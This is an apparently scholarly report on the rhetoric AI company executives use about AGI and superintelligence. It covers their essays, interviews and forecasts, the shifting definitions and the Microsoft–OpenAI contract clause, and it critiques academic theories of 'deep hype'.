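# How technology executives talk about AI's powers and timing, studied as rhetoric

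## Who are the speakers, and why do scholars study their words as rhetoric?

Since about 2023, the people who run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have used essays, interviews, testimony to legislatures and open letters to predict at length what their machines will do and when. Much of this concerns two kinds of future AI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human in most fields.

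In a growing academic literature, scholars study these statements as *rhetoric*, meaning the ways a text or speech persuades. Calling a statement rhetoric does not imply that it is false or made in bad faith. The scholars come mostly from communication, discourse analysis and the social study of science and technology. They ask how the speakers win agreement, whom they present as in charge of the future, and which choices they leave unmentioned.

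### The speakers

Seven men matter most in this report. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who started his career as a biologist, is chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the Claude models. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and still runs it. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, is now chief executive of Microsoft's AI division.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind in August 2026. He became its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and leads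 it. His position differs a little from the others' because Nvidia's main business is selling the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models.

### The texts

The long essay has become these executives' characteristic form. In Fast Company Middle East's *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?*, the business writer Faisal Hoque says it is almost easier to name the technology magnates who have not written one. His examples also include works by people outside the group of seven, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir. Hoque finds the genre odd because manifestos traditionally came from outsiders such as Marx, who wrote his in exile, whereas these authors have capital, thousands of employees and easy access to governments.

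Altman's *The Intelligence Age* runs to about a thousand words and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* to about ten thousand. Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026 has 6,500, according to AsiaOne's *Zuckerberg manifesto sketches out Meta's ambitions for world-changing AI technology* (2026). Most of the essays appear on the author's own website or the company's, where no outside editor intervenes. Google DeepMind has set up a venue for essays on AGI, the DeepMind Institute, and Hassabis signed its opening essay with Shane Legg and James Manyika. Constantin reported the launch in September 2026 in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

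A speaker who gives an interview gives up some control over the message, first to the interviewer and then to everyone who repeats the story. Hassabis spoke to *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026, and 24matins covered the interview for French readers in *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). According to the article, he said that AGI *could* appear by 2028, or even 2029, but in the headline he "foresees" it from 2028. Scholars who study executives' forecasts therefore have to check who added or removed each hedge.

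In testimony, legislators choose the questions, and in the United States a witness who lies to them risks prosecution. An open letter requires many people to agree on one short text. The signatories are not always executives. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development.

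The main texts, in order of date:

- 24 February 2023: Altman, *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (essay)
- 22 March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (open letter; Musk signed)
- 16 May 2023: Altman, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee
- 30 May 2023: *Statement on AI Risk* (open letter; Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed)
- 23 September 2024: Altman, *The Intelligence Age* (essay)
- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (essay)
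- June 2025: Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (essay)
- July 2025: Zuckerberg, *Personal Superintelligence* (essay)
- January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (essay)
- July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* (employees' open letter)
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone* (essay)
- 12 September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (essay)
- September 2026: Legg, Manyika and Hassabis, *Introducing the DeepMind Institute* (essay)
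- October 2026: Hassabis, interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*
- 18 November 2026: Altman, interview with *The New York Times*
- 30 November 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (essay)
- 30 November 2026: Altman and Greg Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future* (essay)

### Reading a sentence twice

Rhetoric is an older and broader field than the study of spin. *Future Talk* (Rich, 2024), a dissertation on how people imagine AI in human communication, adopts the rhetorician Aaron Hess's definition of the field as the study of "meaning-making, identification, and persuasion", often where people argue or deliberate in public. Scholars can therefore ask at least three separate questions about an executive's statement: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, and how it persuades and what the speaker accomplishes by making it.

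Near the start of *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg predicts that in "the next few years, people will be able to use superintelligence" to discover things, build businesses and improve their health. To check this claim as a forecast, a reader needs a deadline and a test for superintelligence. "The next few years" is only a loose deadline, and Zuckerberg describes superintelligence here only as beyond human capacity. The sentence predicts both that such systems will exist and that ordinary people will be able to use them. The second prediction depends less on science than on prices, laws and what companies decide to release.

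The sentence can be read as an act of persuasion. Its grammatical subject is "people", who will *use* superintelligence, and it doesn't mention anyone building it. A reader who accepts that people will soon be using superintelligence has also accepted that it will arrive, though Zuckerberg has offered no argument that it will. He then says that the defining questions of the age are who will have access to it and what we will direct it towards, leaving out whether anyone should build it and how fast. Meta already has an answer to the question of access, a personal agent for everyone, with free versions for billions of people and a paid tier for those who want more computing power.

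The forecast may still prove correct, and Zuckerberg may sincerely believe it. If superintelligence is in general use by 2029, he will have been right, but his sentence will still have moved readers from asking whether it will arrive to asking who it will be for.

Scholars sometimes separate prediction from moral appeal too sharply. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a close reading of one essay by Altman and one by Amodei, discusses Altman's line that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". Barkett reads the line as a moral warrant rather than a prediction, because it makes whoever builds such a future seem to act for humanity and not for a firm. The line does seem to have that moral force, but Altman is surely also telling his readers something about what will be possible, even though the word "can" makes it hard to prove him wrong.

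### The analysts' vocabulary

Five terms recur in the studies. The most familiar is *framing*, presenting a subject so that some features and choices stand out and others drop from view. In the standard account, from 1993, the political scientist Robert Entman argued that framing an issue this way promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Zuckerberg frames AI as a problem of distribution in his "defining questions". Speakers occasionally label their own frames. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say they look at AI development through three lenses: the commercial, the national and the human.

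*Critical discourse analysis* is a systematic method for studying how a text is built to persuade, and Norman Fairclough is its best-known exponent. The analyst asks who acts in the text, who is acted upon, what the author includes and omits, and how the claims relate to the author's position. The work is slow and covers few documents. Barkett concedes that it also cannot show whether a text persuaded anyone. Showing that requires surveys, experiments or evidence of what audiences did afterwards.

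Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology, introduced the third term, *sociotechnical imaginary*, in 2009 to compare how nations pictured their technological futures. They defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. An imaginary must be shared and include a view of how people ought to live, so private daydreams and neutral forecasts do not qualify. Once an imaginary is established, the people who share it stop seeing it as one possibility among several.

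Jasanoff later extended the idea from states to corporations, social movements and professional bodies. As Rich notes, she allowed that an imaginary may begin with a single individual and gain ground through coalition-building or the exercise of power. The concept can therefore apply to chief executives' visions, but only if they become collectively held. Rich treats individual texts as parts of a larger imaginary, never as the whole of one. An essay by Altman is evidence of what he proposes, but close reading cannot show whether others share his vision.

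Stephen Hilgartner's 2015 study of synthetic biology uses the term *vanguard vision* for a vision that is not yet widely shared. A vanguard is a small group close to a technology's development that claims the authority to say which futures are possible and which are desirable. The term arguably fits the AI executives better than "imaginary" does, because it does not assume that the public already shares their vision.

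Finally, the *sociology of expectations* examines how promises about a technology help to bring it about. Harro van Lente studied this in 1993, as did Mads Borup and several colleagues in 2006. An executive's announcement that a breakthrough is near can attract money from investors, draw ambitious researchers into the field, and lead officials to take it seriously. The added money, talent and legitimacy make the breakthrough more likely. On this view, a forecast partly influences whether it comes true, which makes it harder to judge afterwards as simply right or wrong.

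Vague promises seem to work best. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on later work by van Lente and others to argue that a technology with loosely defined uses attracts a wider range of backers and recovers more easily from disappointment, since its promoters can always redescribe the goal. Those who promised insulin could not do this. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that the power to create excitement is unequally shared, and that charismatic leaders have a great deal of it. His preferred term, "hype", needs some care, because it implies that a promise is excessive, and the analysis of rhetoric cannot establish whether that is true.

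Confident expectations are not always self-fulfilling, either. Hoque, in Fast Company Middle East, recalls that in the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted more than 1,000 reactors in the country by 2000. In March 2026 there were 96. The knowledge survived and the reactors worked, but public objections and regulation held back construction.

### Precedents

Promoters of earlier American technologies also spoke like prophets. Vincent Mosco, in *The Digital Sublime* (2004), described how enthusiasts for cyberspace promised an escape from history, geography and politics, and showed that people had said much the same of the telegraph, electricity and radio. Mosco uses "digital sublime" for this talk of transcendence, which presents a commercial technology as the fulfilment of a deep historical, even spiritual, need. Fred Turner traced how the internet's early promoters, in particular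 Stewart Brand and the circle that later formed around *Wired* magazine, turned the computer from a symbol of military bureaucracy into a tool of personal liberation. Zuckerberg still draws on that tradition's heroic inventor when he invokes the brothers in a bicycle shop and "the kid in a garage" on behalf of one of the largest companies in the world. In Barkett's view, journalists, critics and regulators could contest the earlier visions on fairly equal terms, whereas today only a few firms understand what their most advanced systems can do.

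### Experts with an interest

Technology executives know more about AI systems the public has not seen than almost anyone outside their companies, and they are also among those who gain the most when the public believes them.

People inside AI companies do know things that outsiders don't. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) mentions this alongside a report by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders learn such things when a company announces them or when an insider talks.

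The speakers also have a commercial interest in what they say about AI. Hoque points out that the laboratories need customers, partners and whole organisations willing to rearrange themselves around AI products, and that the planned expansion also depends on chips, energy, land, capital and friendly rules. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes executives' manifestos as attempts to establish each company's place in the field. Investors watch these men too. Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news that Hassabis was giving up his title, but Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving at the same time and a flagship model was months late, so the fall cannot be attributed to Hassabis alone.

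Sometimes the two roles meet in a single argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic tries to draw competitors towards safer practice by example, and that this works better for the leading company. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. His reasoning may well be right, but it implies that commercial success serves the public good, and it comes from the person whose company would succeed. Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

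Barkett argues that a chief executive who writes an essay about AI's future does more than advertise an interest he already had. He also helps to create the role of authorised steward of humanity's future, and with it the interests that go with the role. An economist might say instead that firms needing a great deal of capital talk up the future to support their valuations, and talk of humanity to keep regulators friendly. Barkett calls this explanation incomplete. If the essays are only advertising, disclosure rules might deal with them, but if they create authority, such rules would leave most of the problem untouched. It is hard to see how two essays could settle the matter, since we would expect executives to write much the same things under either explanation.

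A better check on the speakers would come from people who share their knowledge but not their position. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* come close, although some presumably own shares in their employers. Outside evaluators may come closer. Amodei says that Anthropic has had evaluators embedded in the company since the autumn of 2026 and has committed to giving them access like that of its own staff.

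## What do executives mean by AGI, and why do the meaning and the date keep moving?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The term was then about twenty years old, and few people in business used it. The physicist Mark Gubrud had written of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and the researcher Ben Goertzel made it the name of a small field, especially through a 2007 book he edited with Cassio Pennachin. Belsunces Gonçalves credits Goertzel and Pennachin with coining the term, and argues that OpenAI then made it respectable among investors and journalists. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, companies revived the idea in the 2010s as shorthand for machines that would rival and eventually surpass human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing.

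### The definitions side by side

Applying OpenAI's test requires deciding whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages. If we count hours, nursing, building, cooking and cleaning weigh heavily, and software without a robot body can do little of that work. Counting wages gives more weight to office work.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, and he often adds that the human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. In one respect this is a stricter test, because a system that lacks even one of those capabilities fails, however much useful work it does.

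Amodei avoids the term "AGI". *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* quotes him calling it "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He instead describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It needs no body, uses a computer as a remote employee would, and works by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each faster than a person. This description is more detailed than OpenAI's or Hassabis's, but nobody has a scale for measuring "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner".

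When Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta was pursuing general intelligence, he told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition of it and that breadth of ability mattered more to him than the exact threshold.

To see the differences, suppose a company releases an agent for office work. It keeps accounts, writes software, answers customers and drafts contracts better than most professionals, and work of this kind earns most of the wages in the economy. But it can't learn an unfamiliar game by watching people play, and it has never produced an original scientific idea.

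| Whose term | The test | Does the office agent pass? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: AGI | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Yes, if we count wages |
| Hassabis: AGI | Has every human cognitive capability | No, since it can't learn the game |
| Amodei: powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | No, since it is only as good as a strong professional |
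| Zuckerberg: general intelligence | Broad ability, with no stated threshold | Nobody can say |

A data centre full of AI scientists, each smarter than a Nobel laureate but unable to lift a patient or lay a brick, would be powerful AI by Amodei's definition. It could still fail OpenAI's test, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, if we measure that work by hours.

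So two executives may name different years for AGI while hardly disagreeing about the technology, or the same year while predicting different things. DeepMind's founders have worked with roughly the same idea of AGI for a long time, and their date has hardly moved either. In 2011 Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and Hassabis's recent estimates fall between 2028 and 2030.

### A definition with money on it

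A loose definition of AGI can cause far more trouble in a contract than in an essay. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI Agreement Officially Dead* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to last only until someone achieved AGI. This gave the partners opposite interests, because OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would do best if AGI was never officially declared. With only the wording of OpenAI's charter to go on, their lawyers could have argued for years about what "most economically valuable work" meant.

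In December 2024, as Belsunces Gonçalves relates, journalists reported that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant can check that figure, but it measures profit rather than intelligence. A mediocre chatbot might qualify as AGI if it earned enough from advertising. The imaginary office agent would not qualify if rivals quickly copied it and forced its price down, because it would never earn $100 billion.

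Belsunces Gonçalves takes the benchmark as a sign that AGI's economic rationale rests more on long-term financial speculation than on proven capabilities. The reports are at least as consistent with a sensible commercial arrangement, though calling the benchmark "AGI" is misleading. OpenAI had capped the returns of its early investors, including Microsoft, and $100 billion was roughly the total they could receive. Microsoft would thus have kept its rights until OpenAI could pay its investors in full.

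Microsoft and OpenAI kept revising the AGI clause in their agreement. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later they dropped the idea. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder reported that the clause was gone, as did The Verge in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*.

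Terms of the contract that used to depend on AGI now depend on fixed dates. The two companies were probably among those best placed to recognise AGI, but with billions of dollars at stake they preferred to rely on dates.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Altman has changed how he uses the term more than anyone else. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity". In December 2024 he told The New York Times's DealBook Summit that it would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Heath, who reported the remark in The Verge, saw it as an attempt to lower expectations. Altman expected the world to go on in mostly the same way, with a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence. He also said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised would not arise at the moment AGI arrived, so his new timetable postponed part of the danger as well as part of the benefit.

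The following month he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and was turning its attention to superintelligence. Around the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, his reason was that OpenAI used a five-level scale of AI, and for each level he could find people who would call it AGI. He hoped the levels would show more about progress than a yes or no could. This is a fair point, but it is hard to reconcile with his confidence about building AGI.

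By October 2025 Altman was using "whooshing" to describe milestones that pass with little effect. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he applied the word to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation. He said the popular version of the test "went whooshing by", and that the world was alarmed for a week or two and then carried on. He expected the same of AGI. Windows Central quotes him as saying it "will come, it will go whooshing by".

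Two months later, on the Big Technology Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2025), he spoke of AGI in the past tense, proposing that everyone agree that it "kinda went whooshing by". He said this was a "fuzzy period" in which some people thought companies had built AGI and others didn't, and he blamed the word because "we never defined that". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the passage. The complaint is odd because OpenAI had published a definition seven years earlier and had reportedly signed another. Perhaps he meant that the field had never agreed on one, which is true.

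He then offered a "candidate definition" of superintelligence as a system that does a better job as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person can, even with AI's help. In September he had used a different test. Fortune (2025) reports that he told the German newspaper Die Welt that an AI able to make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence, and that this would be very plausible in another couple of years. A system that was brilliant only at chemistry could meet the September test, but to meet the December one it would have to govern, which people would have to allow. The December test also gets harder as AI improves, because the human competitor gets better assistance.

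Altman later spoke of AGI as still to come. At Express Adda, an Indian interview event, he called it "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. At other times he hardly separates the two terms. When asked to explain OpenAI's many deals in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he began by saying that the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

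We should expect some of this shifting if AI capabilities grow gradually and unevenly. There would then be no single day when AGI arrived, and an honest observer might well decide that the milestone was no longer useful. But that conclusion also suits a company that still has a great deal of money to raise. OpenAI can treat its founding goal as more or less met without having to show that it was, and use the larger goal ahead to justify further spending.

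Other companies have made the same move, and people already use "superintelligence" in different senses, as they do "AGI". Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The two men probably have different machines in mind.

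### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump gave the word yet another meaning when he signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. He argued that American technology had far outgrown the older name. According to the passage reproduced in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

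Technically the order changes only the name. It defines Super Intelligence as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films meets that definition. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, notes that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them. A new legal definition may follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one.

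A week before the signing, Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. Legislators were still using the term in its narrow sense. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a proposal by leading progressives to ban this one type of AI. In the executive branch's new vocabulary, a ban on "superintelligence" would sound like a ban on all AI, including the systems that recommend films.

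Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that presents an initiative as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times further down. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model close to, or past, "the high bar of super intelligence". Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy". The executives did not write the order, but they may find it useful, because a company that sells the government an ordinary forecasting tool can now use the official term and call it Super Intelligence.

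### Belsunces's theory of deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this looseness keeps money and attention flowing towards AGI, a process he calls *deep hype*.

Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype from deep hype. Ordinary hype centres on a product or a breakthrough. Its promoters suggest that the chance to profit is about to close, investors rush in for fear of missing out, and disappointment often follows. Deep hype lasts much longer. Its promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so hardly anyone can check the promise now, and there is no deadline whose passing would disappoint the audience. He calls it deep because the promised change is profound, its effects are complex, and the story extends so far into the future. Hassabis, for instance, has talked of curing terrible diseases, finding new sources of energy and then colonising the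 galaxy. Belsunces Gonçalves sees the same pattern in nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, but with AGI, the visible progress of generative AI makes the larger promise more credible.

He argues that a network of nine uncertainties sustains the hype. He calls four of them constitutive because they belong to AGI itself. Conceptual uncertainty is disagreement over what AGI is. Application uncertainty is about what AGI would be for. Since it could supposedly do anything, its promoters can present it as the answer to almost any problem. Temporal uncertainty is about when it will arrive. Value uncertainty is about how it would make money, and the $100 billion benchmark is one of his main examples.

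The other five are consequential, meaning that they concern what AGI would do to the world:

- *Governance*: who should control it. Altman has warned legislators about AI's dangers and also founded Worldcoin, an identity and payments project that presents itself as infrastructure for the age of AI. Belsunces Gonçalves objects that the same entrepreneur supplies both the problem and the solution.
- *Economic*: whether it brings abundance or mass unemployment. Altman predicts that many goods will become dramatically cheaper, while OpenAI has co-written a study of how heavily its models could affect jobs.
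- *Geopolitical*: whether it gives one country dominance. Comparisons with nuclear weapons encourage a race with China and help to justify projects such as Stargate, the $500 billion plan for data centres.
- *Existential*: whether it saves humanity or destroys it. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that crowd out present ones.
- *Ethical*: whether building it is a duty. Andreessen has gone as far as to call the deaths that a slower AI fails to prevent "a form of murder".

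People can't invest in an uncertainty until someone turns it into a picture of the future. Belsunces Gonçalves calls these pictures *sociotechnical fictions*. People within science and technology present them through scenarios, metaphors, prototypes and technical papers, and audiences don't recognise them as fiction because they come with scientific authority. He builds on the sociologist Jens Beckert, who argued that investors facing an unknowable future rely on "fictional expectations". These fictions need not be lies. They let people act *as if* something existed, and acting that way may help to bring it about. They also make the thing intelligible, arouse wonder or fear, and set a direction for other people's work, and they are easier to produce than facts.

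Venture capital supplies the money. A venture fund expects most of its companies to fail and relies on a few enormous successes to pay for the rest, so a small chance of a limitless return can attract it more than a good chance of a modest one. A technology that might do anything suits such a fund. Belsunces Gonçalves says that venture investors also speculate on morals, by backing projects that claim to protect humanity's future and presenting themselves as its guardians. He emphasizes that Altman spent more than half his career as an investor. In his view, the fictions attract capital, and the capital and excitement then make room for more fictions. He believes this process serves the political aims of people who distrust democratic regulation and want private companies to steer the technology.

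Belsunces Gonçalves sees a paradox in how executives talk about when AGI will arrive. They describe it as imminent, which is an argument for immediate investment and light regulation, but also as uncertain and perhaps distant, which protects them if it fails to appear. He thinks this paradox explains why the excitement lasts. People hurry, as they do in ordinary hype, but the opportunity never seems to pass.

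### How well does the theory hold up?

Altman's use of the word fits the theory. Within little more than a year, he has said that AGI was coming soon, that it had already arrived, and again that it was coming soon, each time with a larger goal just beyond it. The theory also helps explain why saying "we never defined that" seems to have done OpenAI no obvious damage.

But the paper's conclusions go further than its evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves works from a selection of public statements and doesn't say how he chose them. He infers that vagueness benefits the speakers, but he doesn't measure the benefit. For example, he writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but he doesn't test this by comparing the dates of the forecasts with those of the funding rounds. He also says that the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the largest models, came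 six days after Altman's Senate testimony, but it came almost two months before.

Vagueness can have an innocent cause. Nobody has built AGI, and psychologists have argued about what intelligence is for more than a century. Belsunces Gonçalves himself cites a finding that most scientific papers on AGI fail to say what "general" means. If academics with nothing to sell are just as unclear, the vagueness can't be mainly a corporate strategy, although companies may still benefit from it. The history of the Microsoft contract is also hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply keep the term vague because it is useful to them. The partners tried to define the term, first with a sum of money and then with a panel, before they dropped it.

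Executives also commit themselves more often than the theory suggests. Altman predicted AI agents in the workforce in 2025, and in October of that year he predicted that models would start making important scientific discoveries within two years. Both predictions have dates, so a reader can at least argue about the results. Legg's 2011 forecast was also specific, giving even odds on AGI in seventeen years, yet Belsunces Gonçalves lists it among the fictions that AGI is "just around the corner". Nobody can verify any forecast before its date, so it is more useful to distinguish predictions that people will eventually be able to check from those they never will, and AI executives make both kinds.

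A more serious difficulty is that the theory seems to fit anything an executive says about AGI, so it isn't clear what statement would count against it. An executive who says AGI is near is creating urgency, and one who says it is far off is escaping accountability. Promises of abundance and warnings of disaster are both hype. When Altman says that AGI will change little, Belsunces Gonçalves counts that as ambiguity.

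Altman says that talk of AGI helped OpenAI recruit. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), he recalls that the company's pitch to early recruits was simply "come build AGI", at a time when the idea was heretical. By his account, the pitch put off 99% of candidates but attracted the original thinkers, often for much less money than competitors offered. He is a founder recalling his own success, but his account is close to what the sociology of expectations would predict.

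OpenAI also bases its spending on expectations. Altman told a16z in October 2025 that the company would still expand if it had only its current model, because demand exceeded supply, but would not be "going this aggressive". The extra spending was a bet on capabilities that did not yet exist. He added that OpenAI can see a year or two ahead, so the bet may have looked less speculative to the company than to outsiders.

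The clearest market reaction to an executive's timeline involved quantum computing, another technology on Belsunces Gonçalves's list. In January 2025 Jensen Huang told analysts that very useful quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away, and the next day the shares of several quantum computing companies fell by more than a third. One executive's timeline can evidently move share prices sharply within hours, though these were small companies whose investors had little else to go on.

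The effect is much harder to isolate with OpenAI. Belsunces Gonçalves points to OpenAI's April 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as a stated purpose. By October of that year, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Some investors may have been paying for AGI, and others for a share in one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. We can't determine from the size of the round how many investors had each motive.

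## How do the executives' long essays persuade?

Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024, while OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler found the timing the most interesting thing about it. Perhaps Altman wanted to help close the funding round, to get ahead of a backlash against it, or just to coin a phrase. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October. With no product to announce or finding to report, each man used his own website to describe to general readers what life might be like once machines could do most of the thinking.

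### Two visions from the autumn of 2024

Altman begins *The Intelligence Age* by saying that much of what we will soon do would have looked like magic to our grandparents. He says people are more capable than their ancestors because they inherit a cleverer society, and that AI will add to this inheritance. He predicts that everyone will eventually have a team of virtual experts, and that children will have virtual tutors. He explains that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, keeps improving as people give it more data and computing power. He writes that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days (!)"; three thousand days would be a little over eight years. He also asks society to build enough chips and energy supply to make AI cheap, and warns that otherwise countries will fight wars over it and it will mostly serve the rich.

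In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks the narrower question of what could happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives if everything goes right. He borrows a method from economics. Extra intelligence helps little where something else is scarce, just as an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five such limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He then estimates what extra intelligence would achieve in each of several fields.

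Amodei's strongest argument is about biology. He estimates that the field produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. A small number of researchers make them, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits the pace of discovery. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. The results might include the prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, the end of most cancer and a lifespan of 150 years.

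He is less confident about topics further from laboratory science. He calls 20% annual growth in developing countries a "dream scenario", and he sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy. On work, he expects the present economic system to stop making sense in the long run and admits he has no clear answer about what should replace it.

### Barkett's four operations

Barkett chose these essays because they belong to the same genre and appeared within weeks of each other, while the companies behind them compete and profess different attitudes to risk. Altman, whom Barkett calls a prophet, is brief and declarative, while Amodei, the scientist, writes at ten times the length and hedges constantly. Barkett reasons that if texts this different share a structure, it probably owes something to the position their authors have in common. Using critical discourse analysis, Barkett examines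 each essay separately and then the two together, and finds four rhetorical operations in both.

An author practises *self-exemption* by disowning the role of prophet and then prophesying. Amodei opens by explaining that he seldom talks about AI's benefits because he doesn't want to sound like a propagandist and dislikes it when AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then forecasts the defeat of most diseases, and closes by hoping that we can play "some small role" in making it real. In Barkett's reading, a chief executive who writes about the future of civilisation has to prophesy whatever his misgivings, and stating them makes the prophecy more believable. Barkett does not accuse Amodei of bad faith.

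Barkett's example from Altman is much weaker. Altman writes that the coming age "will not be an entirely positive story" and immediately turns to its tremendous upside. He concedes a risk, but he doesn't disown prophecy or distance himself from people who prophesy. The evidence for self-exemption therefore comes mostly from one of the two essays.

A teleology is an account of events as heading towards a goal. Barkett uses *teleological naturalization* to mean telling history so that a technology which particular companies chose to build, with particular investors' money, looks like the next stage of a natural process. Altman lines up the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then describes a "path" to the Intelligence Age, as if the destination were already there. He recounts how "we" learned to "melt sand" and turn it into chips, using "we" for all of humanity over thousands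 of years. He sums up the technical history as "deep learning worked", which Barkett says makes it seem to have worked as gravity does, without anybody betting on it.

Altman's next line weakens the example a little. He expands the three words to fifteen, ending with "we dedicated increasing resources to it". So he does mention the money, but not whose it was.

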